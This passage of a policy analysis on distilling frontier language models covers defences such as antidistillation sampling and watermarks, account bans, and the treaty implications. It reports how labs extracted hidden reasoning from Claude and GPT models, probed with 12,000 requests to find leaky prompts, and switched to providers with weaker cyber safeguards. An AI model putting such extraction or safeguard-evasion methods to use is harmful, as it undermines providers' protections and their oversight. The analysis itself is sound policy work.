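| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to write the traces |
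|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's GSM8K score by 5 points and a passive student's by 23. With an adaptive student, teacher and student both lost about 5 points, and the provider would have spent nearly three times as long generating each answer for almost no advantage. Discarding the visibly broken traces raised the passive student's score by only 3 to 5 points, so most of the adaptive student's recovery came from the weighting.

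The blend that takes less compute did about as well against adaptive students. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its traces as more readable, and those ratings mostly agreed with a person's on a sample of 30. Antidistillation sampling was also fragile. When the researchers used a smaller proxy at the same strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%, and they had to retune the defence to make the model usable again. A provider that chose the wrong setting would hurt its paying customers much more than its rivals.

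Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound because their distiller only reweighted what it already had. It didn't choose its questions carefully, ask again after a bad answer, or continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tried adding reinforcement learning after distillation, using a very small Qwen model. Defense settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% made the distilled student clearly worse, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, and the student ended up better than one that had never had a teacher. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, so no customer would have paid for the answers.

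### What three commercial models taught a small one

Allouah and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on outputs from three commercial models. They call these outputs "summaries" in one place and "traces" in another. The companies normally return only summaries.

| Training material | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
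| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
| DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student, undefended | about 57 | 15.17 |

On the school problems, the student solved almost none before training or after training on answers alone, but more than half after training on a stronger model's reasoning. Training on summaries of that reasoning helped less than training on the full traces, but still helped a good deal.

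On MATH, bare answers brought the student to 11%, and reasoning raised that only to between 12% and 16%. Gemini's reasoning added less than a point, and Claude's about five. The last row may explain the small gains, because a small open model that anyone can download taught the student about as much as the three commercial models did on both tests. A student with 3 billion parameters, given a few thousand examples, probably can't learn much more from any teacher. We therefore can't infer much from these results about what a student a hundred times larger could learn from the same text. They do show that models' reasoning, in the form companies sell it, can still be useful training data.

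### Worse answers for suspicious customers

A provider can change only the answers it gives to suspected distillers. Anthropic did this openly when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the launch announcement, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, when Anthropic's filters associate a request with distillation, cyber attacks, or biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is notified.

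The substitute, Opus 4.8, is one step worse as a teacher but not useless, and it is one of the models that American agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling. A distiller can also learn from the notice which requests the filter catches. There seems to be no published measurement of how much less a student learns from the substitute.

Secret degradation would avoid that problem, since a distiller who doesn't know that its data is bad will train on it. Anthropic tried something similar for another purpose. Fable 5's safety documentation, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described a plan to limit the model's help with developing advanced AI by altering prompts and steering the model's internal state, without telling the user. Researchers protested, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. It has since updated the document to record the change to a fallback.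 WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but the original passage lists distillation among the areas where users would see the intervention.

The objection to secret degradation is that filters also flag honest customers. Suppose one account in a thousand is distilling, and a filter catches 90% of distillers but also flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag about eleven honest accounts for every distiller it caught. Customers who don't know their answers were degraded may rely on them, and can't complain. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives Anthropic's early data on the visible system, in which more than 95% of sessions had no fallback of any kind. In the rest, fewer than one session in twenty, the customer didn't get the model they had chosen for at least one answer, though this includes fallbacks triggered by the cyber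 and biology filters.

A milder trick is to add false material that an honest user never notices. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic had been silently adding descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on those sessions could presumably learn to call those tools. How well this works is unknown, and the leak will have helped distillers filter out the false descriptions.

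### Marking the text

A provider can also let the distiller have its answers and try to prove the copying afterwards with a statistical watermark, a pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but that software with a secret key can detect. In a common design, the key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each token, and the model slightly favours one of them. In a thousand tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the model uses that half 60% of the time, the count is about 600.

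A student that learns to imitate the wording should pick up part of this bias, which would help identify its teacher. If a tenth of the bias survives, the student would use the favoured half 51% of the time. A thousand tokens would be too few to show this, but in 100,000 tokens the student would use about 1,000 more favoured tokens than expected by chance, or about six standard deviations. Anyone can generate that much text from an open-weight model for very little money. Such an excess would be much better evidence of distillation than the model calling itself Claude.

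A watermark's pattern exists only in the exact words, so it often breaks when someone rephrases the text, as Javaheri and colleagues point out. Some distillers already reword outputs for other reasons. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers had translated them first, which would have replaced every word. Watermarks are also harder to embed in maths and programming, the subjects distillers want most, because often only one next token is correct.

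Even a watermark that survived training would prove only that the teacher's outputs had reached the student, perhaps through the web or another company's model. To let an outside investigator check the result, the provider would also have to share its secret key.

### Why a useful answer teaches

Javaheri and colleagues give a general argument that defences of this kind can't work well. Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove a theorem, and a distiller asks for the same proof as training data. If the provider leaves out steps, both get less. If it keeps every step but changes the wording, the mathematician can still follow the proof, so the content a student model needs is still there. Competition makes it harder to leave out steps, since customers can move to a provider with more complete answers.

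The argument shows that some learning is always possible, but not that it is always easy. A defence would still be useful if it doubled the number of answers a distiller needed, or forced it to use far more computing for reinforcement learning. In tests so far, defences have created only modest extra work for distillers, but those tests used small models and maths problems. Defences may work better when a task takes an agent hundreds of steps and a summary leaves out most of what the agent learned along the way.

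Providers do better when they can withhold a whole subject. Anthropic's filters stop Fable 5 from answering many cyber questions, and they reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber skills. The filters also block some legitimate questions from security professionals. No provider could withhold programming in general, because many customers pay for it.

A provider has even fewer ways to defend its outputs when a user asks the model for a grade. The provider can't summarise a one-word verdict, and making the verdict wrong would also harm honest customers who use the model to check work.

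Libon and colleagues worry that companies and governments will treat an untested defence as real protection. They want anyone who claims a defence works to state how many requests the assumed distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and what the provider's interface lets it do. An agreement that relied on providers to protect their outputs would need the same details. Providers design the interface and can try to limit the number of requests by controlling who gets an account and how much each account can ask.

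## Have restrictions on API access stopped distillation so far?

Restrictions on API access have not stopped distillation so far. American providers have made it harder to collect large amounts of text from their models, which may have helped delay one Chinese model in late 2026. But according to the providers, the accused laboratories kept going through each round of restrictions by opening new accounts, moving to another provider, or buying conversations that other people had already had with the models. Restrictions can probably slow a very large campaign, but they are unlikely to stop a small one because it needs so few answers.

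### Terms, borders and identity checks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms against training competing models bind only the customer who accepts them. A laboratory that buys access through a reseller doesn't accept them in its own name, and an American company would probably struggle to enforce a contract against a laboratory in China.

Providers next tried to block whole countries. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block API traffic from places it did not serve, and the block began on 9 July. This kind of block filters requests by their apparent origin, so traffic relayed through a third country can get through. Anthropic later tied 5,380 fraudulent accounts to one Moonshot operation, and most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

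In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Under a revised privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask some users to prove their age or identity, for instance by scanning a passport or driving licence, according to the Miami Herald. But the revised policy leaves out business and API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, and the API is the easiest way to collect answers in bulk. In September, Anthropic wrote that it can also demand identification from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from a country it doesn't serve, and that it bans those that fail. It did not specify which products this covers.

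Even a thorough identity check only establishes who opened the account, not where the model's answers go afterwards. Some resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and those companies would have passed any check.

Until September 2025, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could still become an Anthropic customer. That month, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve. The rule works only if Anthropic can find out who owns a customer. A year later, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to itself. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had created it to collect users' conversations with American models as training data.

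### Finding and closing accounts

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). That total covers every kind of violation, so it is little help in estimating how much distillation the company stopped.

Distillers replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's operation first ran on nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and that when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic shut down a platform in May 2026 that gave virologists in excluded countries covert access to Claude, and its operator was back within days. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests that the accounts it already controlled gave it access to each new model with little extra effort.

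Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and close them together. It has also made the most valuable material harder to get. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how Claude's reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face bans, usage limits, and charges for blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the charges began on 24 September and apply even when Claude generates no answer. Honest customers are sometimes charged too. Anthropic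 puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a developer who sends 10,000 requests a month could have up to about ten wrongly blocked.

OpenAI reports a similar result in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its own test, automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning that the model had generated earlier. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

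These are large improvements, if they hold up. The companies reported both figures themselves, and Clubic notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques. A low average success rate also helps less if a distiller can find one method that works and reuse it. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, found that a few exposed Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on those. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would still produce about 24 successes, although bans and charges for blocked requests now make such a search more expensive.

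Anthropic's figures also measure only the extraction of reasoning tokens, which is narrower than distillation. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number extracted is "10 to 100 times lower", or a cut of 90 to 99%. A student model can also learn from final answers, summaries and the steps an agent takes with its tools, which customers still receive. OpenAI treats these visible outputs as the baseline for distillation in its own study of how cyber skills transfer. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and its figures don't cover what the same laboratories take from other companies.

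### Moving to another provider

The clearest case of a distiller changing providers is Z.AI (Zhipu). Anthropic reports that before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees judged the safeguards to be weaker on another American company's best model and on the older Claude Opus 4.6, so they switched to the other company's model and used Opus mainly to grade its responses. The Tribune reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government's AI testing centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. So Fable's safeguards apparently didn't keep Z.AI from getting useful cyber training data elsewhere.

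Something similar may have happened after Anthropic tightened its defences in the autumn. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot then relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that the report relies largely on anonymous sources and that no one has published technical records to support it. OpenAI's updated safeguards may since have made this harder. Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*.

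If distillers go wherever the defences are weakest, providers have a strong reason to warn one another. Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities in February 2026. But competitors who exchange information can run into antitrust law, which forbids collusion. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report from April that companies in the Frontier Model Forum were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. The article argues that such narrow sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back until the government issues guidance. The government gave similar guidance in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that they could share information about cyber attacks. Congress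 wrote that protection into law the following year.

A provider can avoid most of these problems by not selling its strongest model to the public. Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and in September it reported that it had seen no attempts to distil either one. This is unsurprising, since a distiller can't simply open an account, but Anthropic may have missed some attempts. The provider gives up sales to everyone else, and honest users outside the selected organisations can't use the model. The restriction also helps only until someone sells an equally capable model to the public.

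### What Washington has done

The White House issued its memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four government commitments: to share information with AI companies about the campaigns and who was behind them, help companies coordinate against them, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum itself imposed no penalties. The security agencies' September advisory, which also recommended defences, partly meets the commitments on information and best practices.

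Michael Kratsios, who signed it, also argued that distillation is a poor foundation for a competitor. Axios quotes his prediction that as detection improves, foreign developers "should have little confidence" in the models they build this way. Z.AI's experience with Fable partly supports this, since the company lost a source of data when the safeguards improved. But losing access to the teacher model doesn't make an already trained model worse.

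The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify which companies had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts, and it would create a public list of those responsible. The government would also have to examine how they did it and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. A Just Security article considers this valuable because the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese lab depends on distillation.

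The bill provides for two main penalties. The Commerce Department and other agencies would vote on whether to add the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. The president could also freeze their property and ban transactions with them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but would not have to. A writer in Just Security thinks this discretion is useful because the president could hold off if a laboratory stopped its campaigns and made verifiable commitments. However, the threat would only give the government leverage if the companies expected it to be carried out.

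The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, and it appears to have gone no further. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which would still have to pass both houses. In September, the Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that efforts to sanction distillers had not led to any official action.

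The Entity List on its own looks weak against distillation. The Commerce Department added Z.AI, under the name Zhipu, in January 2025, but by Anthropic's count the company still sent more than 3.4 million exchanges to Claude over 17 days in June and July 2026. Blocking sanctions would be much stronger because they would also affect payments, hosting and licensing. But they could harm American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, so a Just Security article recommends that the government design exceptions and transition periods before imposing them.

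### What the law forbids now

American law doesn't forbid distillation as such. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* reports the commentator Kevin Xu's point that it does not legally count as intellectual property theft. Copyright protects human authorship, so a provider probably has no copyright in its model's answers. The provider would also have difficulty claiming the answers as trade secrets, because it sells them to customers. The model's hidden reasoning might be easier to protect as a trade secret, since the provider tries not to reveal it, but this seems untested in court.

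A distiller can still break the law to get access, for instance by using stolen payment cards or API keys, both of which Anthropic says are common. A laboratory that buys a finished set of conversations may have done neither, and may never have accepted the provider's terms. American export controls cover advanced chips and, since November 2026, some remote use of them. Anthropic keeps Chinese customers away from Claude under its own policy. None of the bill's provisions that Just Security describes would require providers to check who their customers are.

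### What the restrictions don't reach

Transfer stations, which resell access, remain the most obvious gap in the restrictions. They serve many ordinary customers who want American models and can't buy them directly, so they would stay in business even if no laboratory distilled anything. Some also secretly save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such records from data vendors for its distillation work.

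Purchased conversations are especially hard to stop because the original request may be legitimate. Someone asks Claude to fix a program, and the conversation becomes training data only when somebody later sells it. By then, the provider has already answered the request and can't block it. Closing the account prevents future sales but doesn't recover the conversations already sold.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Since real customers wrote these requests, they would have been much more varied than the repeated prompts that usually reveal distillation, but Anthropic still identified them.

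Other material is public. Colville notes that people post datasets they market for distillation as Claude Fable 5 outputs. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) used 5,000 examples from a public collection of Fable 5's programming work to train a 9-billion-parameter model. The provider can't see who downloads a public dataset or how often. It may be able to get a dataset taken down, but existing copies remain.

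Outputs from older models also remain useful for training. Colville reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and concluded that its training data included outputs from an older Claude model, but not from Fable 5. If he is right, Moonshot could have improved K3 without access to the newest model.

### How small a leak is enough

How much a leak matters depends on how many answers the distiller needs. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish its total daily traffic, but the total must exceed the nearly 3 million exchanges a day that Alibaba sent at its peak.

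Each of Wang's 5,000 examples was a single turn by the model, so it corresponds roughly to one exchange. Alibaba's campaign sent that many every two and a half minutes, and they amount to 0.17% of 3 million. The table gives the same calculation for other collections mentioned earlier. The last two columns assume that a provider's defences reduce the flow by 90% or 99%, as Anthropic claims for the reasoning data.

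| Collection | Exchanges | Time at 3 million a day | Time after a 90% cut | Time after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford group's final training set | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Wang's examples | 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| Berkeley's Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours | 14 hours |
| Stanford group's full set of questions | 59,000 | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |
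| DeepSeek's six distilled models | 800,000 | 6.4 hours | 2.7 days | 27 days |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, as Anthropic counted in February 2026 | 16.4 million | 5.5 days | 55 days | 18 months |

Even a defence that blocks 99% of a large campaign would let through enough for a small distillation project within a day. Banning accounts quickly doesn't help much either. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting, but a campaign running at Alibaba's peak rate would collect 250,000 exchanges in that time. A new campaign would probably start more slowly, but the Stanford group needed only 1,000 good examples.

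At the largest scale, the restrictions look much more useful. At Alibaba's rate, collecting as much data as Moonshot and MiniMax did would take less than a week. Cutting that rate by 99% would stretch the collection to a year and a half. By then the teacher would be out of date, and the distiller would want to start again with a newer model. A few thousand examples probably wouldn't do much for a model with trillions of parameters.

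The table makes collection look easier than it would be for a company interested in agents. At 50 exchanges per programming task, 17,000 finished tasks need 850,000 exchanges, which would take 28 days after a 99% cut. Many of the leaked answers would also lack the hidden reasoning, which would make them less useful for training. But the calculation covers only one provider, and a distiller can collect from several at once or add purchased conversations. Clubic reports that Anthropic has given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation. One trillion tokens is more than 200 times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used for its six distilled models, so even a very small part of that traffic could have been useful for distillation.

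### What slowed Z.AI and Moonshot

The strongest evidence that restrictions have affected Chinese models is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Reuters concluded that the efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese AI development.

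Reuters' reporting is weak evidence that safeguards against distillation delayed GLM-5.5. Two people told Reuters that the model was late, but only one linked the delay to the safeguards, and only "partly". That person was anonymous, and a company may prefer to blame a missed deadline on an American rival rather than on its own engineering. GLM-5.5 was also very large, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4. Delays in training runs of that size are unsurprising, and safeguards on Claude would have little effect on pretraining.

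Moonshot's longer schedule has even less to do with distillation, because the person who described it said it would apply only if the company lost all its overseas computing. HeadTopics reports that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027, and that China currently has too little computing capacity available to make up the loss. Moonshot maintains that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's design, not distillation.

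A separate American rule on the remote use of chips threatens Chinese companies' access to overseas computing. Since 19 November, it has required licences when data centres outside the United States provide Chinese companies with advanced computing above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that were already providing this computing have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

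The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so it can't easily explain why the model wasn't ready. Some companies may have reacted before it took effect, though. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* relays reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and that Nvidia had told partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The most plausible reading is that safeguards contributed to Z.AI's delay so far, and that the chip rule is why the release may slip into 2027.

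Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner, because they interfere with the fine-tuning behind intermediate releases. He expects restrictions on computing to matter more for the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model and the kind of release Chan would expect measures against distillation to slow. Z.AI was perhaps able to release it because it had collected the training data earlier.

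The chip rule should also affect the two companies differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI has been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. If Z.AI's updates start running late while it still has enough computing power, the safeguards will be a more likely cause than they are now.

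## What could a state under a training cap gain from distillation if access were closed?

If access were closed, a state under a training cap could no longer collect new answers from frontier models, but it would keep the open-weight models it had downloaded, the answers it had stored and the student models it had trained. If the cap bound every state, these would bring a lagging state most of the way to the frontier, which would have nearly stopped advancing. If rivals kept training larger models, a state relying on what it had kept would fall further behind every month. Both cases assume that providers can close access, which they have not managed so far.

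### What the state would keep

Open-weight models are probably the most valuable part of the stock, because a cap would stop the state from training equally capable models. Epoch AI has estimated the computing used to train several of them.

| Open-weight model | Released | Training FLOP (estimate) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
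| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.AI) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

A state under the 10²⁴ cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could download all of these models, though it could not lawfully train any of them. They report that the computing needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, it would be more than a year and a half before a run at the cap could match Kimi K2.5, and until then the state's best base model would be a downloaded one.

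Fine-tuning the downloaded model would fit easily under the cap. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 1.2 million GPU-hours, while distilling one takes about 622.

Some states would also have a large archive of answers. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. If each message came to 10,000 tokens, the lower of the two figures Nathan Lambert assumed for earlier campaigns, the archive would hold 1.8 trillion tokens. The draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of R1's size on about 450 billion tokens. The companies may hold four times as much text as one lawful run could use. Much of it is probably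 repetitive, since an agent sends the same material again at each step, and most of it lacks the models' hidden reasoning. Even so, these companies could reach the computing limit before they ran out of answers to train on.

The archive would also stay useful as better base models appeared, because a developer can train a new student model on old answers. It could include usage logs, which Lawfare (2026) calls a "wonderful by-product" of the Chinese AI ecosystem that feeds distillation. The state's existing student models could also generate training text and serve as teachers for on-policy distillation.

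The state couldn't query closed models released after the cut-off, or ask older ones about subjects its archive missed. It would also lose closed models as graders, and saved outputs couldn't replace them because they can't include grades for answers the student model hasn't written yet. Z.AI, which used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade responses, would need another grader. An open-weight model could do the job, as DeepSeek-V3 did for R1, though it would probably judge the hardest work less reliably.

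### If the cap bound every state

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same basic form and lets people keep using existing models. Under such a treaty, the best models on the day it took effect would remain about the best for some time. A state that was behind could distil from them until its student models came as close as their base models allowed, after which it would have little more to learn from those teachers.

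Closing access on the same day would deny a lagging state only a limited amount of capability. Open-weight models were about four months behind the closed frontier in the first half of 2026, so even a state with no AI companies could get that close by downloading them. It would need the closed models only to close the remaining gap, which would not grow while the frontier stood still.

The gap with the frontier would be larger for some skills than for others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities open models have. A lagging state that had lost access might therefore match the frontier in competition maths but remain well behind in other subjects.

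A lagging state that failed to gain a capability through distillation could go without it for years. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 66 times the proposed cap. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, nearly four years would pass before a training run within the cap could match it. Until then, distillation would be the quickest way to approach the largest closed models, and the companies that owned those models would decide who could try it.

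Such improvements would also keep the frontier from stopping completely. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research and allow only approved methods in monitored training runs. They note that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh, roughly two years' worth of ordinary improvement. A state whose researchers found something similar could train a much better model under the same cap, and other states could then distil from it if they got access.

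### If rivals kept training

Under a one-sided cap, the teacher improves while the capped state's own training runs can't grow. Suppose the best models can now usually complete tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. The next month adds about 2 hours, and the twelfth adds about 13, taking the total to 80. A later month of access is therefore worth more, provided that the student can still learn from the newer teacher.

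Now suppose access closes on a day when the student matches the best closed model. If the student never improves, then after t months the frontier's task length exceeds the student's by a factor of

2^(t/4)

After a year the factor is 2³, or 8, and after two years it is 64.

The student is unlikely to stand still, though, because the state's developers can go on with their own research and reinforcement learning. If that work doubles the student's task length every d months, the factor becomes

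2^(t/4 − t/d)

A state that doubled its model's task length once a year would be behind the frontier by a factor of 4 after one year and 16 after two. If it doubled task length every six months, it would be behind by a factor of 2 after one year and 4 after two. The gap stops growing only if the state improves as fast as the frontier.

An open-weight teacher makes a larger difference. If someone keeps releasing open models that are four months behind the frontier, and each new student matches its teacher, the factor is 2^(4/4), or 2, and it stays there. These releases would add nothing for the first four months, because the existing student would still be at least as good as they were. Allowing two months to collect answers and train raises the factor to 2.8. If each student reaches only half its teacher's task length, the factor is 4 even with no delay.

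| What the state can rely on after access closes | Frontier's lead after 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8× | 64× |
| Own progress, doubling every 12 months | 4× | 16× |
| Own progress, doubling every 6 months | 2× | 4× |
| Open-weight teacher 4 months behind, matched at once | 2× | 2× |
| Same teacher, two months to train each student | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| Same teacher, student reaches half its task length | 4× | 4× |

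These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the frontier's task length doubled every seven months instead of four, the student that never improved would be behind by a factor of 3.3 after a year. Starting the student at the frontier's level is also generous. If it began at half that level, it would be twice as far behind in the first three rows, but the rows with an open-weight teacher would not change. The four-month lag comes from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and the lag in task length may differ.

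The lag could also shrink. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that in each generation, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. But that trend arose without a cap, and a cap might remove the open-weight teacher altogether. Four of the five models in the table above came from Chinese companies, and each took more than four times the computing that the draft treaty would allow. If China were capped, it would have to stop making the open models that other states rely on and that its own laboratories use to train one another's models.

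American companies release open models too, but GPT-OSS-120B was at least six months behind at release, since OpenAI's o3-mini had scored slightly higher in January 2025. With a six-month lag, the factor is 2.8, not counting any delay for training. Closed-model companies would also have a good reason to stop releasing open models if a rival under a cap was the most eager user of them.

Closing access could also slow open-weight developers, if they distil from closed models. Researchers put the gap between Chinese and American models at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that it could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times article. Doubling a four-month lag would raise the factor in the illustration from 2 to 4. Khan's estimate implies that Chinese developers would fall further behind and then keep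 pace, whereas the student that never improves keeps falling further behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that changes to distillation, including regulation, will not decide the balance between open and closed models. Neither forecast covers developers under a training cap.

### What limits the gain

The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so a cap would restrict the usual substitute for a teacher model. Beren thinks Chinese laboratories could use reinforcement learning to manage without American models' answers. This seems plausible for a laboratory with plenty of chips, but American companies now spend more than half their computing on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

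R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero took 142,000 GPU-hours to train. At an H100's full speed, that would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or five times the draft treaty's limit on further training of existing models. As with the earlier GPU-hour estimates, the real figure is lower, so a careful developer might fit a similar run under the limit, but not a much larger one. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning usually gives worse results than distillation and costs substantially more. A teacher model, or an archive of its answers collected before access closed, would therefore be worth more to a state under the cap than to one without a cap.

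The base model sets another limit, as the 3-billion-parameter student in the tests by Allouah and colleagues showed. A larger base model can learn more, but under a one-sided cap the teachers would keep growing while the best base the state could train or download stayed about the same size. The base would also become outdated, because its pretraining would contain nothing about later events or newer software. With 10²³ FLOP, a model of R1's size could train on only about 1% as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain its larger V4 model. The state could let the model search for recent facts, but it could not thoroughly update the base.

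The Shanghai Jiao Tong University project described earlier shows how unevenly skills transfer. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) distilled OpenAI's o1-mini into a 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that beating o1-preview does not mean beating the teacher. The project had to work around o1-mini showing only a summary of its reasoning, which may explain part of the shortfall.

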